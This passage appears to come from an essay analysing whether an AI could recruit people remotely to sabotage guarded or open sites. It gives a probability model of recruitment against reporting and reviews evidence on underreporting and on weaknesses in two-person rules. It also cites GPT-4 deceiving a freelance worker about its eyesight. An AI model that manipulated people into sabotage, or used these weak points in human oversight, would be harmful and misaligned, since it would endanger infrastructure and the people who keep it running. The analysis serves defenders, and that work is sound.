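| Kind of act | Access | Skill | Reliability | Timing | Knowledge of the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing on information | Often a particular job | What the job already requires | Another source may do instead | Usually flexible | Not needed |
| Paid ordinary labour | What any customer or tenant has | An ordinary trade | The client can hire someone else | Usually flexible | Not needed |
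| Damage at an open site | None | Little | Matters little if many targets would do | Flexible, unless it has to coincide with something | Not needed, though the person usually sees that it is damage |
| An insider's act at a guarded site | Authorised, sometimes for two people together | Knowledge of the equipment | Matters a lot, since there may be no second chance | Often tied to a shift or to other events | Hard to hide from someone who knows the equipment |

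Remote handlers already obtain information, which can help them plan but does no damage by itself. David Slater gave military secrets to someone he knew only from a dating site, and the Air Force technicians at Tel Nof sold pictures of their base to a stranger for very little money.

Paid ordinary labour is probably the easiest to obtain. People routinely do lawful work for clients they have never met, and seldom ask what it is for. GPT-4 needed only one lie, about having poor eyesight, to get a freelance worker to solve a puzzle for it. A bank or landlord that checks the client's identity may be a bigger obstacle than the worker's conscience.

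Handlers have also got people to damage open sites many times, mostly by paying or deceiving them. The evidence closest to sabotage for love is the FSB's account of the 56 dating-chatbot users it has detained. According to RIA Novosti, the FSB says that Ukrainian handlers posed as women, and arson suspects say in an FSB video that the handlers blackmailed them with personal data. Sputnik's *Recruited via Telegram* (2026) also describes the crimes as committed under pressure. The Russian state owns both outlets, and people in custody can hardly speak freely on camera. But even if the account is accurate, affection only got the suspects talking to the handlers, who then used blackmail to make them set the fires.

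No remote handler is clearly recorded as having persuaded an insider to sabotage a guarded site, though handlers have seldom asked for this. Insiders do damage guarded sites without a handler. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) cites a study by the US nuclear regulator that found 32 possibly deliberate acts of damage at 24 reactors and construction sites between 1974 and 1980. Insiders were suspected in most of them. In 2012 someone, apparently an insider, tampered with a backup generator at the San Onofre nuclear plant in California.

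The usual motive seems to be a grievance. Bunn and Sagan also cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure, in which 92% of the cases followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute. So insiders can do this kind of damage and sometimes want to, but nobody has shown that a remote friend can make them want to. Employers can address these grievances at little cost by dealing with complaints and with bosses who bully staff.

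Even a successful act of sabotage rarely gives anyone lasting control, because other people repair the damage. Bunn and Sagan want nuclear sites to prepare for such repairs, for example by making sure they can restore electric power quickly. A takeover plan that relied on sabotage might therefore need several acts at once, or a way to exploit the disruption before it ended. Each extra act requires another person who agrees to do it and succeeds on time.

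### A model of success and reporting

A simple model shows how much these requirements matter. Its numbers are invented, because nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose a handler approaches people one at a time, and each person does the act successfully with probability *a*, reports the approach with probability *r*, or does neither. People who do neither don't affect the outcome, so if one report ends the campaign, the chance that the handler succeeds before being reported is *a*/(*a* + *r*). If one person in 1,000 does the act (*a* = 0.001) and one in 20 reports it (*r* = 0.05), this is 0.001/0.051, or about 2%. Approaching more people can't raise that chance, because each new approach is 50 times as likely to produce a report as a success.

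If nobody ever connects the reports, the handler can make all 1,000 approaches, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 63%. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which the authorities recognise the campaign only at the tenth report.

| People approached | Reports never connected | Tenth report ends the campaign | First report ends the campaign |
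|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 18% | 2.0% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 18% | 2.0% |

People who worry about scale argue that an AI talking to thousands of people will eventually find one who agrees, while others think it will give itself away long before that. With these numbers, the AI would find someone if reports stayed isolated; otherwise, it would be exposed first. The campaign would have to survive until the 35th report to have an even chance of success.

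Connecting the reports helps less at a site with only 30 suitable insiders. It cuts the handler's chance of success there only from 3.0% to 1.6%, because the handler soon runs out of people to ask. But a handler who can use any of several hundred similar sites is running a large campaign, even if each site sees only a few approaches, so sharing reports between sites matters a great deal.

Needing several successes at once makes the handler's task harder. Suppose the plan needs one success at each of five sites, with 1,000 approaches at each. Even if nobody connects the reports, the chance of success falls from 63% for one site to about 10% for all five (0.63 to the fifth power). More approaches can also make up for this, since 5,000 at each site would raise the chance to about 97%, but few guarded sites have 5,000 people with the right access. If the first report ends the whole campaign,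 the chance of five successes before it is about three in a billion. These figures also overstate the handler's chances, because they assume that people who agree early will wait for the others without changing their minds.

In theory, a two-person rule also greatly reduces the handler's chance of success. Suppose the handler approaches people in pairs, both must agree, and either may report. Both agree one time in a million, while at least one reports almost 10% of the time. The chance that the handler succeeds before a report falls from 2% to about 0.001%.

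That last figure holds only if the two people decide independently. They might not if both hear the same false story or come under pressure. If the second person agrees whenever the first does, but each still decides separately whether to report, the handler's chance of success is about 1%. The rule then helps only because two people might report instead of one. If they also report or keep quiet together, the chance returns to 2% and the rule doesn't help.

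A good deception would also change the numbers for each person, since somebody who thinks they are helping the police has less reason to refuse and almost none to call the police. If a convincing story raised *a* to 0.01 and lowered *r* to 0.01, the handler would have an even chance of succeeding before someone called the police. Callers in Russia have used this kind of story, and it is now used elsewhere too. In July 2026 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, warned that Russian recruiters were posing as Ukrainian law enforcement to get people to prepare arson and terrorist attacks, the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal reported. The SBU said it had exposed dozens of such attempts since the start of the year, according to UNN, another Ukrainian outlet. That count includes only the attempts the SBU found, so it doesn't show how often the story works.

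Recruitment attempts can also affect one another in a way that helps the defenders. If one person reports an approach, the site may warn everybody, and the next person approached is then much more likely to recognise what is happening.

The model also assumes that a report arrives in time to stop later approaches, which might not happen if an AI made all its requests at once. If it asked 1,000 people to act on the same day, there might be about 50 reports and one act at around the same time, and the result would depend on how fast somebody responded. But the AI would first have to spend weeks or months winning the trust of 1,000 people, any of whom could report the contact before it had asked for anything.

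### How often people report

I found no measurement of how often employees report a recruiter's approach, so the 5% in the model could be far too high or too low.

The nearest evidence concerns other things that employees must report. US rules require people with access to classified information to report arrests, drug use and other matters. In *Personnel Security Underreporting*, Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues (2019) checked how many such events reached the Defense Department's personnel security system. They took events that another part of the department had already recorded and looked for a matching security report within a window of up to six months.

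Most events had no report. The share without one ranged from 65% to 99%, and it was at least 91% for failed drug tests. Reports filed late or under the wrong heading would have counted as missing, so the true rate of failure to report may be somewhat lower. But these events were serious and fairly clear-cut, and some office already knew about each of them.

People could be more or less likely to report a stranger's approach than a colleague's arrest. Reporting a stranger gets no colleague into trouble, which should make it easier. But a target who has flirted with the stranger, taken money or already passed something on would have to admit it. Dickerhoof and colleagues point out that the department would rarely learn of unreported blackmail unless a friend happened to mention it during a later background check. Targets can also refuse without reporting the approach. Most of the Israelis whom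 Iran's network approached on Facebook broke off contact, but that alone would not have warned anyone else.

The model's results would change a lot if reports of recruiters went missing as often as many of these events did. If only one in ten reports reached someone who could act on it, the effective value of *r* would fall from 0.05 to 0.005, and the handler's chance of succeeding first would rise from 2% to about 17%.

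Colleagues do not reliably report warning signs. *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern* (Wood and Marshall-Mies, 2003) found that coworkers report less often than supervisors, although both have a duty to do so. Later research for the Defense Department attributes underreporting to loyalty to the group, dislike of informing on people, and doubt about whether a problem is serious enough. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008 and spoke openly to other workers about holy war. The rules required them to report suspicious behaviour, but according to Bunn and Sagan, apparently none of his fellow union members did. Yemen later arrested him over alleged involvement with al-Qaeda.

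In the study of computer sabotage that Bunn and Sagan cite, 97% of the insiders had worried a supervisor or coworker before the attack, and their organisations had ignored the signs. The figure covers only people who went on to commit sabotage, so it doesn't show that nearly all sabotage is preventable. Many employees whose behaviour worries colleagues never damage anything, and if an organisation investigated all of them, people would soon learn to hide their troubles.

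Reports also have to reach someone who can compare them. In the United States, many go to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees about 10,000 companies that work for the Defense Department. One of its officials said in 2025 that it received 30,000 suspicious contacts a year and distilled them into 4,000 or 5,000 credible reports of enemy activity, according to Air University's *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries*. The agency could therefore notice a pattern, but a report about an odd online friendship would be one of more than 80 arriving on an average day.

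In April 2026 GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the same agency's computer system lacked analytical tools that would make risks and regional trends easier to spot. The agency was also carrying out less than 40% of its required inspections of contractors' sites. These findings cover industrial security in general, but they make it doubtful that a single report would end a campaign spread across many companies. The truth is probably somewhere between the columns of the table, and better tools for comparing reports would help the defenders even if people were no more willing to refuse.

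A site could estimate how often its staff would report a suspicious approach by staging harmless ones, much as companies send staff fake phishing emails. The test would have to be a surprise, unlike a mock attack at the Y-12 nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee, where managers of the guard force told guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings would be targeted, and the contractor collected bonuses for the results. Staging a long friendship would be cruel, but a site can learn a lot by staging an odd first message or an unusual phone request.

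### Two-person rules in practice

Laboratory evidence counts against the assumption that two people decide independently. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, ran a bribery game with 192 participants. One player could send money to an official, who could keep it and return a favour that cost outsiders more than the two players gained. With one official, 25% of the possible corrupt deals went through. In another version, two officials had to agree, each with the same personal stake as the single official. If they still disagreed after a one-minute text chat, the honest option took effect.

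The deals went through 47% of the time, compared with the 6% or so expected if the two officials had decided independently (0.25 × 0.25). When the officials had to split the bribe, 42% of deals still went through. Schikora concludes that pairs were better at working out what would be profitable over the ten rounds of the game, and that arguments about profit crowded out concern for others.

Both officials in the game had a veto, but they could not report anyone and faced no punishment. The harm was limited to small sums taken from other participants or from a charity donation. Talking a colleague into wrecking equipment is presumably harder than talking a stranger into a profitable move in a game. Even so, the result is a strong reason not to estimate a two-person rule's protection by multiplying two small probabilities.

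Other experiments have had mixed results on whether involving a second person reduces corruption. In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) added a second person on the briber's side, which made no difference when people played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. In *Easier Together*, Verbel (2024) found that people were more willing to take part in bribery, which needs a partner, than in embezzlement, which a person can commit alone, even though the two games had equivalent outcomes. If sharing responsibility makes wrongdoing easier, a partner who is meant to act as a check could sometimes make it more likely.

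Criminals have also defeated two-person rules outside the laboratory. In 2004 thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast, where two managers had to work together to open the vault. The thieves held both managers' families hostage and forced the two men to help. Prosecutors later accused one of the managers of taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. An AI without a body can't take hostages, but the robbery shows that pressure on both people can defeat a two-person rule. Threats by telephone, which some callers in Russia have used, could in principle do the same.

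Insiders also recruit each other, as the technicians at Tel Nof did. Bunn and Sagan cite a database of crimes in which conspiracies among insiders made up about 10% of cases. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts published in 2014, none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. In the database, guards committed 41% of the insider thefts from guarded sites outside the nuclear industry, so making a guard the second person isn't a complete safeguard. Most of the insiders in the database wanted money, and the data omit conspiracies that failed because someone refused to join.

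A two-person rule also has to be put into practice. After Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked many files from the US National Security Agency in 2013, the agency set out to require two people for access to its data centres and machine rooms. An audit by the Department of Defense Inspector General listed this among the measures the agency had fully or partly put in place. But at the end of March 2018, the agency's own inspector general found that it still hadn't implemented the rule correctly, according to Engadget's *NSA has yet to fix security holes that helped Snowden leaks*. The agency had an obvious reason to hurry and still hadn't managed it after nearly five years, so a power company's written policy is poor evidence that its staff follow the rule.

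Sites can make a two-person rule harder to defeat by pairing people at random. Suppose 30 people are qualified for a critical step and the site picks two of them for each shift, at short notice. Two recruited insiders would then work together on only about one shift in 435, which would make it hard for a handler to have the act done at a particular time. Random pairing doesn't protect against a caller who tells the same false story to whichever two people are on duty. For that, calling back on a known number is a better check.
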